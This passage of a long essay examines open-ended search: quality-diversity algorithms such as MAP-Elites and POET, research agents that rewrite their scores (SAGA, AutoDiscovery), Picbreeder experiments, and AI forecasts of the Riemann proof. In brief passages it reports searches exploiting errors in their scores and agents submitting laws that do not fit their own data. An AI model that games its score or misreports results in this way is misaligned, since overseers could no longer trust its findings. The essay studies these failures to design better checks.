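Work on the Riemann proof since November gives some support to this worry, because people know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet properly understand why. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide for human readers, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, although the computer-checked version has no such gaps. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but still omits an essential arithmetic bound.

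That may not last. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. The work on matrix multiplication has gone further. OpenAI's argument for a faster method did not spell out the calculation, but four weeks later *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave it explicitly. Pass also developed a general technique for reducing many polynomial multiplications to fewer, so here a machine-made answer did lead to ideas that other people can use.

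In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. This is a fair point about length, but it does not answer the complaint about incentives, because a company that wants a benchmark result can stop once a computer has verified the proof.

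### Were these goals only one step away?

Stanley and Lehman exempt modest goals from their criticism, so they can reply that successes like Apollo had become modest goals by the time anyone achieved them. *Review Essay* reports that they see the Moon landings this way. NASA faced real unknowns, but it could break many of the steps down into engineering problems, which nobody could have done in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon.

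Someone could have made that judgement about Apollo beforehand. An engineer in 1961 could list what the programme still lacked and name a plausible method for nearly every item, while Verne's contemporaries could not have written the list. Counting the items for which nobody can name a method is a rough test of how ambitious a goal is, and it can be done before the outcome is known.

Forecasters did much worse with the Riemann hypothesis:

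- In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the medallists, said in an interview that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October Tao thought the problem was still beyond AI and speculated about a joint proof by humans and AI around 2050.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.
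- Skilled forecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of prize problems that includes this one, by the end of the year.
- Claude, asked about a 40-day window, put the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

One surprise does not prove that forecasters are bad at this. Events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so the skilled forecasters may have been reasonable. An estimate of 1 in 2,000 is harder to defend. Tao's remark in March described the kind of step required quite well, since the proof joins areas that people seldom combine, although the later estimate of the date was far off. Alpöge was not convinced that the problem would be solved until the second half of October, after finding a new proof of known,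 related theorems. So someone deep in the work could tell about a month ahead that the goal was close, when almost no one else could.

After the announcement, prediction markets raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in about a week, though little about the problem itself had changed. Mowshowitz thinks the old figure was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

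The reply explains nothing if people can tell that a goal was one step away only after someone has reached it. Every success would then count as a modest goal and every failure as an ambitious one, so no evidence could count against the argument. A weaker version holds up. Direct attempts on the Riemann hypothesis failed for more than 150 years, and one succeeded after other people had built the tools. But this doesn't help a mathematician decide in October 2026 whether to try. The distance also depends on who is searching. A model that has read the literature of every field may be one step from a result that is ten steps away for a specialist.

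### Reviews of the book

Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* criticizes the book for repeatedly returning to Picbreeder and natural evolution, and for making large historical claims without trying to validate them. The criticism of the historical claims is fair, because anyone can pick anecdotes that suit a thesis. But the review gives too little weight to the maze and walking experiments, although these also involve small, simulated problems.

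The same reviewer argues that people do not have unlimited time to sort through everything a search turns up, so they need some idea of what is worth keeping. The reviewer finds Stanley and Lehman's appeal to interest too thin to provide one.

*Planning for greatness* (2016), a column about the book in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, summarizes the book's claim as "objectives can be self-defeating". In the column's account of the Picbreeder car, which differs slightly from Stanley's, a user might find a car by breeding from someone else's picture that already looks slightly like one, even though its maker had something else in mind. Breeding the earlier pictures with a car as the goal might well have failed. But a visitor who wanted a car and looked through everything other people had published could have spotted that picture and started from there.

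## The case for keeping a goal and also storing varied results

A Picbreeder visitor who found a starting picture this way would be using the goal to choose among pictures that other people had made by following their own tastes. Some computer scientists use a similar approach, called quality diversity, in their search programs. The program scores every result against the goal, but it also keeps low-scoring results, provided that each is the best found of its kind.

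Lehman and Stanley, though critics of objectives, helped to start this approach. In 2011 they combined novelty search with a performance score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, recall their reasoning that judging every kind of creature by one score, such as speed, is like making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers. Lehman and Stanley's program therefore compared each simulated creature's performance only with that of its 15 nearest neighbours, the creatures most similar to it.

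### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Mouret and Clune turned the idea into a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites:

1. Choose a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Divide each feature into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Create some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep only the one with the higher score.
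3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its occupant with a small random change, and measure the copy's score and features.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard the copy.
5. Repeat the last two steps until time runs out.

Suppose the goal is the fastest possible robot, and the grid has four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and heavy or light. The program starts with four random robots. A and B are both short and heavy and run at 5 and 4 kilometres an hour. C is short and light and runs at 3. D is tall and heavy, keeps toppling over, and runs at only 1. A and B belong in the same cell, so the program keeps A, which is faster, and discards B. It keeps D, although B is four times as fast, because no other robot is in D's cell.

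It then makes three copies. E, a copy of A, is short and heavy and runs at 6. F, a copy of D, is tall and light and runs at 2. G, a copy of F, is also tall and light, but a small change to its gait lets it use its long legs and run at 9.

| Cell | Start | After E | After F | After G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, heavy | A, 5 | E, 6 | E, 6 | E, 6 |
| Short, light | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 |
| Tall, heavy | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 |
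| Tall, light | empty | empty | F, 2 | G, 9 |

G is the fastest robot, and it descends from the two slowest. Now compare a program that also holds four robots but replaces the slowest whenever a new one is faster. It starts with A, B, C and D, and when E arrives it drops D. It can no longer produce F by copying D, and if F turned up some other way, the program would reject it for being slower than the other four. (With luck it could still succeed. If it happened to copy D before it made E, F would take D's place, and copying F next would produce G.)

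This protection leaves less effort for improving the fastest robot. MAP-Elites picks parents without regard to speed, so once all four cells are full, only a quarter of its copies come from the fastest robot. In a grid with thousands of cells, that share is far smaller.

Even so, the algorithm can outperform a search that pursues only the goal. Mouret and Clune tested it on a task in which a neural network looks at eight pixels and has to tell whether both the left and right halves contain a pattern of interest. Their grid sorted networks by connection cost and by how clearly they divided into modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, given the same number of trials. Mouret and Clune described these results as preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments.

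They also traced where the good networks came from. Most had parents with fairly similar features, and no parent in their sample was more than half the map away. But the full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks often passed through many different regions. Similarly, each picture between the alien and the car looked much like the one before it, even though the car looked nothing like the alien.

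### Switching goals between pictures and obstacle courses

Researchers call it goal switching when a copy does well in a different cell from its parent's. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune studied it in 2015 with a program called the Innovation Engine, which bred pictures without human visitors. Wang, Lehman and colleagues describe the program in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). It had a cell for each class of object in ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the 2012 contest. A trained neural network scored each picture by how confidently it assigned the picture to a class. The program altered the best picture in one class and tried the result in all the others.

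The ancestors of a successful picture had often been champions in seemingly unrelated classes. Mouret and Clune report that the experiment also included separate searches for each class, which produced lower-scoring pictures. Both methods had the same goals and scoring method, so the comparison supports the value of sharing results between goals. The ancestry alone would not show this, since a direct route might have worked as well. However, the scores measured the network's confidence, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had also found that such networks can be very confident about pictures that people cannot recognise.

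POET, which Lehman, Clune and Stanley helped to design, generates the goals as well. It starts with a simulated two-legged robot on flat ground and periodically creates new courses, with obstacles such as gaps, stumps and rough surfaces, by altering ones that its robots can already handle. It admits a new course only if the parent course's robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favors courses unlike earlier ones. It trains a separate controller (the neural network that steers the robot) for each course, and regularly tests whether a controller from one course does better on another than that course's own controller.

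One early transfer shows why this can help. A robot had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, which worked well enough that further training didn't change it. POET then created a course with small stumps and trained a copy of the robot there. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. After POET moved it back to flat ground, it developed a faster upright walk and scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling robot on flat ground for the same time without transfers, it reached only 309.

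They then tested whether more direct methods could solve the courses that POET had solved. A robot needed a score of 230 to pass. They trained robots from scratch on five courses, five times per course, with the same learning method POET used. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Many of the robots had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

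A fairer comparison was with a method that built up to the hard course gradually. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles slightly larger each time the robot scored 200. Wang and colleagues sorted the target courses into three levels of difficulty. The gradual method often solved courses at the lowest level but fell well short at the upper two. POET also tried to replace each course's controller with ones transferred from other courses. It made roughly 19,000 such attempts per run, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved no courses at the highest level in three runs.

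These controls are strong evidence that results from other tasks can matter, but two features of the comparison favoured POET. The gradual method received as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. This excluded POET's training on its other courses, and POET could have 20 courses active at once. Wang and colleagues also chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee to reach a target chosen beforehand, which is what a person with a fixed goal would want.

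### A proof, and what it assumes

Suppose a city can afford ten air-quality sensors and wants to place them where they will together give the most information. Each added sensor helps, but it helps less when many others are already in place. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) proved in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* that on problems of this type MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value in polynomial time on average. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They compared MAP-Elites with a program like the one that dropped robot D, which keeps the same number of candidates and replaces the worst. On at least one problem of this type, that program needs exponential time on average to reach even about half of the best value.

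The grid in this proof sorts plans by the number of sites in each. A plan with three sensors usually scores worse than one with ten, so a program that selects only by score tends to drop it. MAP-Elites keeps the best three-sensor plan it has found, and adding one good site to that plan may give an excellent four-sensor plan.

The gap is wider for a second problem, which is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. MAP-Elites takes polynomial time on average to get within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest possible weight. On some instances, the other program needs exponential time to get below a factor of 2^(m+1)/m. For 20 elements, these factors are about 4 and about 105,000.

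The second program's failures are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often it would fail in practice. The proof also depends on a well-chosen grid, which sorts plans by size and so suits a problem in which people can build good large plans from good small ones. The second program is also a weak comparison, because a simple greedy method, which keeps adding whichever site raises the score most, has the same 63 per cent guarantee without storing varied results. The proof therefore shows that storing varied results can make up for a program's poor use of its score, but someone who understands the problem may be able to use the score well from the start.

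### Systems that rewrite their scores

A robot's speed is easy to measure, but a computer's estimate of a drug molecule's value can be badly wrong, and a program that searches hard enough will find molecules that score well only because of those errors. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGA, a system that keeps the broad aim but revises how candidates are scored. Its inner loop searches for candidates that score well. In its outer loop, language-model agents examine the results for faults and write new scoring functions for the next round. Scientists can take part or leave all of this to the agents.

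In one test, SAGA's task was to design new antibiotics against *E. coli*. It began with scores for antibacterial activity and safety and a rule against copying known structures. A version that could not revise its objectives raised predicted activity but worsened other qualities, and its molecules looked much less like usable drugs. In the fully automatic version, the agents detected this conflict. They also found that many top candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, so they added a score for metabolic stability.

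Du and colleagues had 28 of SAGA's molecules made. Four stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth at the test concentration when combined with a compound that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. One of the four also showed little toxicity to two kinds of human cell at its effective dose, though it still needs to be more potent. This is a respectable start for a drug search, but because all 28 molecules came from SAGA, we can't tell from the laboratory tests whether fixed objectives would have done worse.

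A second test evaluates the revised scores more directly. SAGA designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, to attach to a protein that matters in cancer treatment, and three of them did. SAGA's combined score separated the designs that attached from those that did not (p = 0.03), while none of the standard measures did so alone.

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, ran a comparison that SAGA's tests lacked. Their agents wrote programs to solve logic puzzles with many true-or-false variables. One version invented new scores as it ran and combined them into a single ranking, giving more weight to scores that agreed with the rest. Another kept one score that an expert had chosen. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest puzzle that each version's programs could usually solve.

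| How the agents scored programs | Largest puzzle usually solved, in variables |
|---|---|
| Evolving scores | 1,280 |
| Evolving scores, without an agent to review them | 905 |
| Fixed expert score, first run | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert score, second run | 640 |

The fixed score produced both the best and the worst result in the table. It also led to the fastest program that Zhang and colleagues tested on the largest puzzles. (An earlier run with evolving scores had reached 1,810.) There are too few runs to tell which approach is better on average, but they show that a fixed score doesn't have to hold a search back.

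The fixed score still had a weakness. In an archive of 414 programs, it gave second place to a program that had never been tested on a puzzle with more than 320 variables, because that program's results on small puzzles happened to fit a very favourable curve. The combined ranking put it 172nd. But weighting scores by agreement will not catch every such error. Zhang and colleagues point out that most scores can share the same mistake and reinforce one another. An unusual score that happens to be right would then lose influence.

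### Following surprise

In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave their system datasets but no research question, and let it choose what to investigate. They doubted that diversity alone would guide it well, because there are so many possible hypotheses and some groups are much less promising than others. They also distrusted scores for interestingness, since scientists often disagree about what is interesting. They instead guided the system with Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much an experiment changes a language model's beliefs.

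Suppose the system asks the model ten times whether a hypothesis is true, and it answers yes twice. Given the experiment's result, the model answers yes nine times out of ten. The system estimates the model's belief as the share of yes answers across both rounds, after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. The estimate rises from 3/12, or 0.25, to 12/22, or about 0.55. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate crossed one half. If the model had answered yes only seven times after the experiment, the estimate would have reached 10/22, or about 0.45, and the result would not have counted.

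The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree. It favours branches that have produced surprising results, but it also returns to branches it has rarely tried. An unsurprising result stays in the tree and can lead to a surprising one later, much as robot D led to G.

On 21 datasets, with up to 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising results than other search methods. This is partly to be expected, because its search was designed to find them. Better evidence comes from a human study of more than 500 hypotheses, in which experts in the field were also surprised by about two-thirds of the findings scored as surprising for the model. Neither result shows that the findings were important, and a faulty analysis can also produce surprising findings.

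### One signal to steer and another to certify

AutoDiscovery's main comparison used surprise both to guide the search and to grade it. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research should keep these two jobs separate. They base this on fuzz testing, which finds faults in software by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so crashes alone give a fuzzer little guidance. Many fuzzers therefore also record which parts of the code each input reaches. An input that reaches new code is worth keeping and altering further, even if it causes no crash. Reaching new code does not prove that there is a fault, so a separate check determines whether there is one.

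He and colleagues want research agents to have a similar progress signal for every experiment. It could measure, for example, whether the experiment ruled out an explanation or sharpened a prediction. The signal should take few resources to measure, track real progress, and be hard to game. Whether a result counts as a discovery should then depend on a held-out test, which the agent never sees while searching. This test might be a laboratory experiment in drug research, or a replication by another team in other fields.

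They make three predictions:

1. A good progress signal will predict which candidates pass the held-out test. With a fixed budget for testing, choosing candidates by that signal will yield more confirmed discoveries than choosing them by an uninformative signal or by final results alone.
2. Agents that use feedback to choose their next experiment will make more confirmed discoveries for the same cost than agents that simply make repeated attempts.
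3. Reporting only what passes the held-out test will lead to fewer false discoveries than reporting whatever scores highest on the progress signal.

He and colleagues propose controlled experiments for all three, and accept that their claim about progress signals is wrong if no signal predicts the held-out results. The evidence from fuzzing is mixed. Fuzzers that reach more code tend to find more faults, but the one that reaches the most code does not always find the most faults.

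Their example comes from DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which an AI agent experiments in a simulated world and tries to work out its laws. They went through 31 old runs and found two common failures. Some agents submitted laws that did not fit their own data. Others had a wrong law that fitted all their data, because they had looked only at conditions in which it gives the same answer as the right one.

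So He and colleagues added a small panel with two readings. One showed how badly the current law fitted the data, compared with the noise in the measurements. The other showed the range of conditions the agent had tried. After each experiment, the agent had to respond to the panel in a sentence before going on. (When they put the same readings at the top of the instructions instead, the agent never mentioned them.)

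In each of two runs, one without the panel and one with it, the agent tried twelve laws in turn in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the panel, its error on its own data stayed above twenty times the noise level. Its final law predicted the particles' paths well enough to pass that part of the held-out test, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the panel, the agent got stuck at the same point, but in the fourth round it decided that the poor fit might mean the particles had different charges, and that more data of the same sort would not help. The error then fell from 19.6 to about 2 times the noise level. The agent identified the three kinds of particle, its explanation scored 1.0, and its error in predicting paths was 90 times smaller than in the run without the panel.

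This compares one run with the panel and one without, in a single world, and He and colleagues offer it only as proof that the method can work. The agent might have had the same idea on a second try without the panel. Having to stop and comment after every experiment might also have helped, regardless of the readings. A third run with a panel of irrelevant numbers would have helped separate these explanations.

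### Choosing the kinds and the signal

Someone still has to decide what counts as a different kind of result, as Kistemaker and Whiteson found with novelty search. If the designer had sorted the robots by colour, and A and D had both been red, MAP-Elites would have discarded D at the start and lost the route to G.

The goal limits the damage, however. The fastest robot overall is always the fastest in its own cell, so MAP-Elites never loses its best result, no matter how badly the designer chose the cells. If every robot fell into one cell, the program would keep the fastest and copy it. Poorly chosen cells can still waste a great deal of effort, but novelty search with a poor description of behaviour is worse off because it has no score to fall back on. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) similarly argues that a search needs some push towards quality when its measure of diversity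 is unrelated to the behaviour people want.

A designer may also not need to sort results into kinds. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity.

He and colleagues reply that their approach differs from quality diversity because nobody has to design the signal by hand. A fuzzer records which code an input has reached, which describes what the program did, not how close it came to a fault. They take quality diversity's features, by contrast, to describe progress towards the goal. That description does not fit MAP-Elites, since a robot's height and weight do not measure how close it is to being fast. Designers also chose the readings on their physics panel, which were fit and range. But the agent found the three kinds of particle without the designers having to build them into the panel.

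## Experiments with evolved pictures, digital organisms and simulated circuits

Picbreeder kept the ancestry of the pictures its users published. Researchers could therefore take a picture that people had bred without planning it, make it the goal of an automatic search, and test whether selecting for similarity to that picture would reproduce it. Experiments with self-copying computer programs and simulated circuits leave similar records, which researchers have used to study how a search arrives at something complicated.

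### How Picbreeder draws and breeds pictures

Each picture on Picbreeder comes from its own small neural network. For each pixel, the program feeds the network the pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its distance from the centre. The network returns the pixel's brightness and, in colour pictures, its hue and saturation. The network's units compute simple functions, such as sine waves, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetrical.

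Suppose x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and one unit computes e^(−x²). The unit gives the same value, about 0.78, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Anything the network draws using only this value and the height y will be mirrored on the two sides. A single unit can therefore make a whole face symmetrical, and a later change that adds an eye on the left also adds a matching eye on the right.

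A Picbreeder user starts either from random networks with only five connections or from a published picture, and starting from a published picture is called branching. NEAT, the method from the maze experiments, then alters and enlarges the networks from one generation to the next.

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that by 2011 the site's users had published more than 7,000 pictures and worked through more than 140,000 generations. People who breed pictures alone usually stop after 10 to 20 generations, so branching let the site's users reach pictures that no single user would have had the patience to breed. The site attracted almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything.

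### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley chose six greyscale pictures from the site and tried to breed them again with Picbreeder's own software, using a score for likeness to the target instead of a user's choices. They raised the population from 15 to 150, allowed up to 30,000 generations, and made 20 runs for each picture.

The score compares the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the same features of the target. For each feature, the difference is

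d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

where c is the candidate's value and t the target's. The program averages d over all the features to get an error, and the score is 1 minus the square of that error. A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. If every feature is off by 0.1, the error is 0.39 and the score is 0.85, which passes. If every feature is off by 0.5, the error is 0.92 and the score is only 0.16.

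They first checked that this score could guide a search at all. They gave the program the correct wiring for the simplest picture, so it only had to adjust the strengths of five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, half the time within about 135 generations. In the main experiment, the program had to find the wiring as well.

| Target | Generations when users bred it | Its network then (units, connections) | Successful runs of 20 | Average generations when successful | Average network then (units, connections) |
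|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6, 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7, 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10, 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9, 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25, 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23, 57 | 0 | – | – |

The ancestors of the original pictures suggest why the score did so badly. The Skull descends from pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. When a user bred the Eye, the pictures looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. The only automatic run that succeeded with the Eye went through pictures that did look like one, and it took about 400 times as many generations as the user. Woolley and Stanley conclude that likeness to the target is the wrong test for a stepping stone, and that a stricter measure of likeness would do even worse because it would penalise the doughnut and the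 dish more heavily.

This is good evidence for the resemblance claim, but it does not show directly that the targets were deceptive. Woolley and Stanley had a working route to every target and a program that could score each ancestor, but they report the ancestors' pictures without their scores. The doughnut may have scored lower against the Skull than its parent did, or it may have scored slightly higher while rival pictures scored higher still. In the second case, the score would have favoured the doughnut over its parent, and the search might have needed only to keep more varied candidates.

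Woolley and Stanley also found that even when the program succeeded, its networks had about two to five times as many connections as the originals, except for the Eye, where the number rose from 16 to 24. They think this happens because the score rewards each small correction to one part of the picture, and each correction adds a little structure to the network.

The networks may instead have grown because the runs were long. NEAT keeps adding units and connections, so a network that has evolved for thousands of generations will tend to be larger than one from the first generation, however the pictures are selected. Woolley and Stanley report that all 60 final networks, ten for each target, had between 12 and 27 units and between 15 and 34 connections. This includes the networks evolved toward the Skull and the Butterfly, whose original networks had 57 and 75 connections. The automatic runs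 therefore produced networks of roughly the same size for every target, too large for the easy pictures and perhaps too small for the hard ones. Runs that selected pictures at random for the same number of generations would have shown how much of the growth came from the score.

### How much the failures prove

A search that ran to the end could test 4.5 million pictures (150 × 30,000) without finding the Skull. The users who bred it needed about 1,100 (74 generations of 15). This comparison overstates the users' advantage because it counts only those whose work happened to lead to the Skull. All users together had seen at least 2.1 million pictures by 2011 (140,000 generations of 15), most of which led elsewhere.

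Woolley and Stanley also picked the Skull after someone had found it. Picbreeder's users could have found any of countless interesting pictures, but the automatic search had to produce the Skull. For a fair comparison, users would also have to breed the Skull from scratch, which Woolley and Stanley say is virtually impossible even for people. They take this as evidence that people have no special insight into how to reach a chosen picture. But it also means that people choosing by eye fail at the same task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the score did and how much came from having to reach one remote target.

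Woolley and Stanley answer that a search should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, and that evolution never had to produce the same organism twice. This standard is sensible for a site where people make pictures for pleasure, but less useful to someone who needs a particular result, such as a vaccine for one disease.

The scoring method also matters. It compares pictures pixel by pixel, so an excellent skull shifted slightly to one side could score lower than a grey blur in the right place. Woolley and Stanley reply that no measure of likeness would have picked out the doughnut. That is probably true, but a score can measure other features of the goal. Left-right symmetry entered the Skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything looked like a skull, and a score that rewarded symmetry could have favoured the picture that first had it.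 Anyone who wants a skull knows that skulls are symmetrical, so using such a score would not have required knowing the route in advance.

A search can also keep the original target and change which pictures survive. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* (2019), Adam Gaier, Alexander Asteroth and Jean-Baptiste Mouret proposed that quality diversity would find more stepping stones than search by a score alone. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, report that quality diversity helps when the targets are known Picbreeder pictures, while search by a single score fails. If so, the target was only part of the problem, and discarding everything that scored badly made it worse.

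Six pictures are also too few to show that setting a target does more harm when the target is more ambitious. Users evolved the Warp in only five generations, fewer than the Crescent took, and its network was smaller than the Eye's. Yet no automatic run reproduced the Warp, while 11 reproduced the Crescent and one reproduced the Eye, so something other than the number of steps must have made the Warp hard to reproduce.

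### Replacing the people

When Woolley and Stanley replaced users with a score, they gave the search a target and also removed people who can see a face in a few smudges and who tend to like symmetry. An experiment that removes the people without adding a target can help separate the effects of these two changes.

Earle and colleagues ran one with the AI version of Picbreeder mentioned earlier, in which AI agents that can interpret pictures took the users' place. Each session lasted 20 generations, after which the agent had to publish a picture. They did six runs of 2,000 sessions for each setting, and compared the results with the human archive and with runs that made every choice at random.

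| Who chose the pictures | Visual variety | Match to common objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.089 |
| AI agents, standard setting | 0.614 | 0.087 |
| AI agents with 1,000 different personality descriptions | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.080 |

Higher numbers are better in both columns. Nobody in this table had a target, but the agents in the standard setting produced pictures that were scarcely more varied than random choice did. Taking away the objective therefore doesn't produce a rich collection by itself. Much depends on who chooses, and also on how much the choosers differ, since the 1,000 personality descriptions closed most of the gap in variety. (They had a cost: between 10 and 20 per cent of those collections consisted of noisy patterns that nobody could interpret.)

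Earle and colleagues also compare how people and agents bred a picture of a car. The published ancestors of the human car include a face, an eye and a frog, while those of the agents' car include a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. This is one pair of pictures, and the agents had no car in mind either, but it shows that a search can sometimes reach a car through pictures of closely related things.

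### Ordinary training reproduces the pictures

The main result of 2011 looks different now that Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, have reproduced the Skull, a Picbreeder butterfly and an apple in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It calculates, for every connection at once, whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error, then adjusts them all a little in that direction, instead of trying random changes. After 100,000 rounds, the trained networks drew pictures almost identical to the originals.

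Training of this kind follows closeness to the goal as strictly as a search can, and it reached the Skull without any information about doughnuts or dishes. So the claim that making the Skull an objective puts it out of reach is too strong, though it holds for the evolutionary search that Woolley and Stanley ran, with their score and settings.

The shape of the network made a large difference. Kumar and colleagues first converted each Picbreeder network into a layered one with many more possible connections. When they kept the Skull's original, sparse wiring and trained it from random connection strengths, all three attempts got stuck. A likely reason is that a network with spare connections can usually reduce its error through some small change, so it gets stuck less often. Even when the goal and the score stay the same, whether the score misleads a search can depend on what changes the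 search can make.

Kumar and colleagues found that the trained networks were less orderly inside than the originals. Each unit responds to every pixel, so its behaviour can be drawn as a picture. In the original Skull network, these pictures are orderly and become symmetrical early on. The network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The patterns in the trained network are jumbled, and their left and right sides do not match until the final output, after 12 layers.

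In the orderly kind of structure, which they call a unified factored representation, the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. In the disorderly kind, a fractured entangled representation, the network stores the same regularity several times and mixes features that should be separate. In the original networks, changing one connection opens and closes the Skull's mouth, changing another makes it wink, and changing another swings the apple's stem. In the trained Skull, changing a connection only distorts the picture.

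Kumar and colleagues judged this mostly by eye and chose examples that showed each kind of network at its best, though they also released the full set. To check whether their way of examining the trained network was hiding order in it, they changed many connections together in random directions. The original Skull still changed in orderly ways, but the trained one did not.

This places the harm in what someone can make from the picture next, rather than in the picture itself. Training reaches the Skull reliably, so it is the better method for someone who wants only that picture. Someone who wants to go on from the Skull to other faces would probably do better with the network that users bred. A search guided by a goal may therefore reach the goal and still leave a poor stepping stone.

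Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, test whether a network's internal structure has practical effects. Networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One of their examples is the function y = |x|, which is symmetrical about zero. Suppose a well-organised network computes it as k × |x|, with k = 1. Training the network on only positive numbers, with a target slope of 1.1, changes k to 1.1, so the negative side changes to match. Training on positive numbers with a slope of 1 then restores both sides. In a network that handles the two sides by separate but entangled means, the first round of training can distort the negative side, and the second round includes no negative numbers to correct it.

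They repeated such cycles with hand-built networks for this function and with Picbreeder networks for pictures. In both cases the well-organised networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones. The advantage depends on the new material fitting the network's structure, and too large a jump can break that structure. A more direct test of stepping stones would be to let people breed pictures from both versions of the Skull and count how many new ones they liked.

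It is harder to say that the fixed goal caused the disorder. Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways: its networks start small and grow, its users like symmetry, and they find simple patterns before complicated ones. Kumar and colleagues say they do not know how much each difference contributes. They take the bloated networks of 2011 as a sign that the lack of an objective matters more than NEAT does, but those networks may have grown for the other reason given above.

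Later work shows that a network trained to reproduce a fixed picture can become partly organised. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept key parts of a Picbreeder network's wiring, reset the other connections, and trained it to reproduce the same picture. Many of its internal patterns came out symmetrical. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units whose patterns were nearly the same as another unit's. In one case, this cut the number of connections from 5,477 to 343.

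To measure the result, they changed each remaining connection slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. No connection passed this test in networks of the same size made by three standard methods of removing connections. Some connections passed in every network made by their own method, but only if the network had about the right number of layers for its picture. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting by training new networks to copy the internal structure of well-organised ones. The target stayed fixed in both cases, so pursuing a goal does not have to produce a disorganised network. But someone first had to learn what good structure looks like from examples that Picbreeder's users supplied.

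### Digital organisms that learned to compare numbers

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied a search in which intermediate results brought a measurable benefit, unlike pictures on Picbreeder, whose only use is to please someone. The experiments used Avida, a computer world inhabited by digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. Copying errors sometimes mutate the programs, which compete for space and for the energy they need to run. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and began with identical copies of one 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

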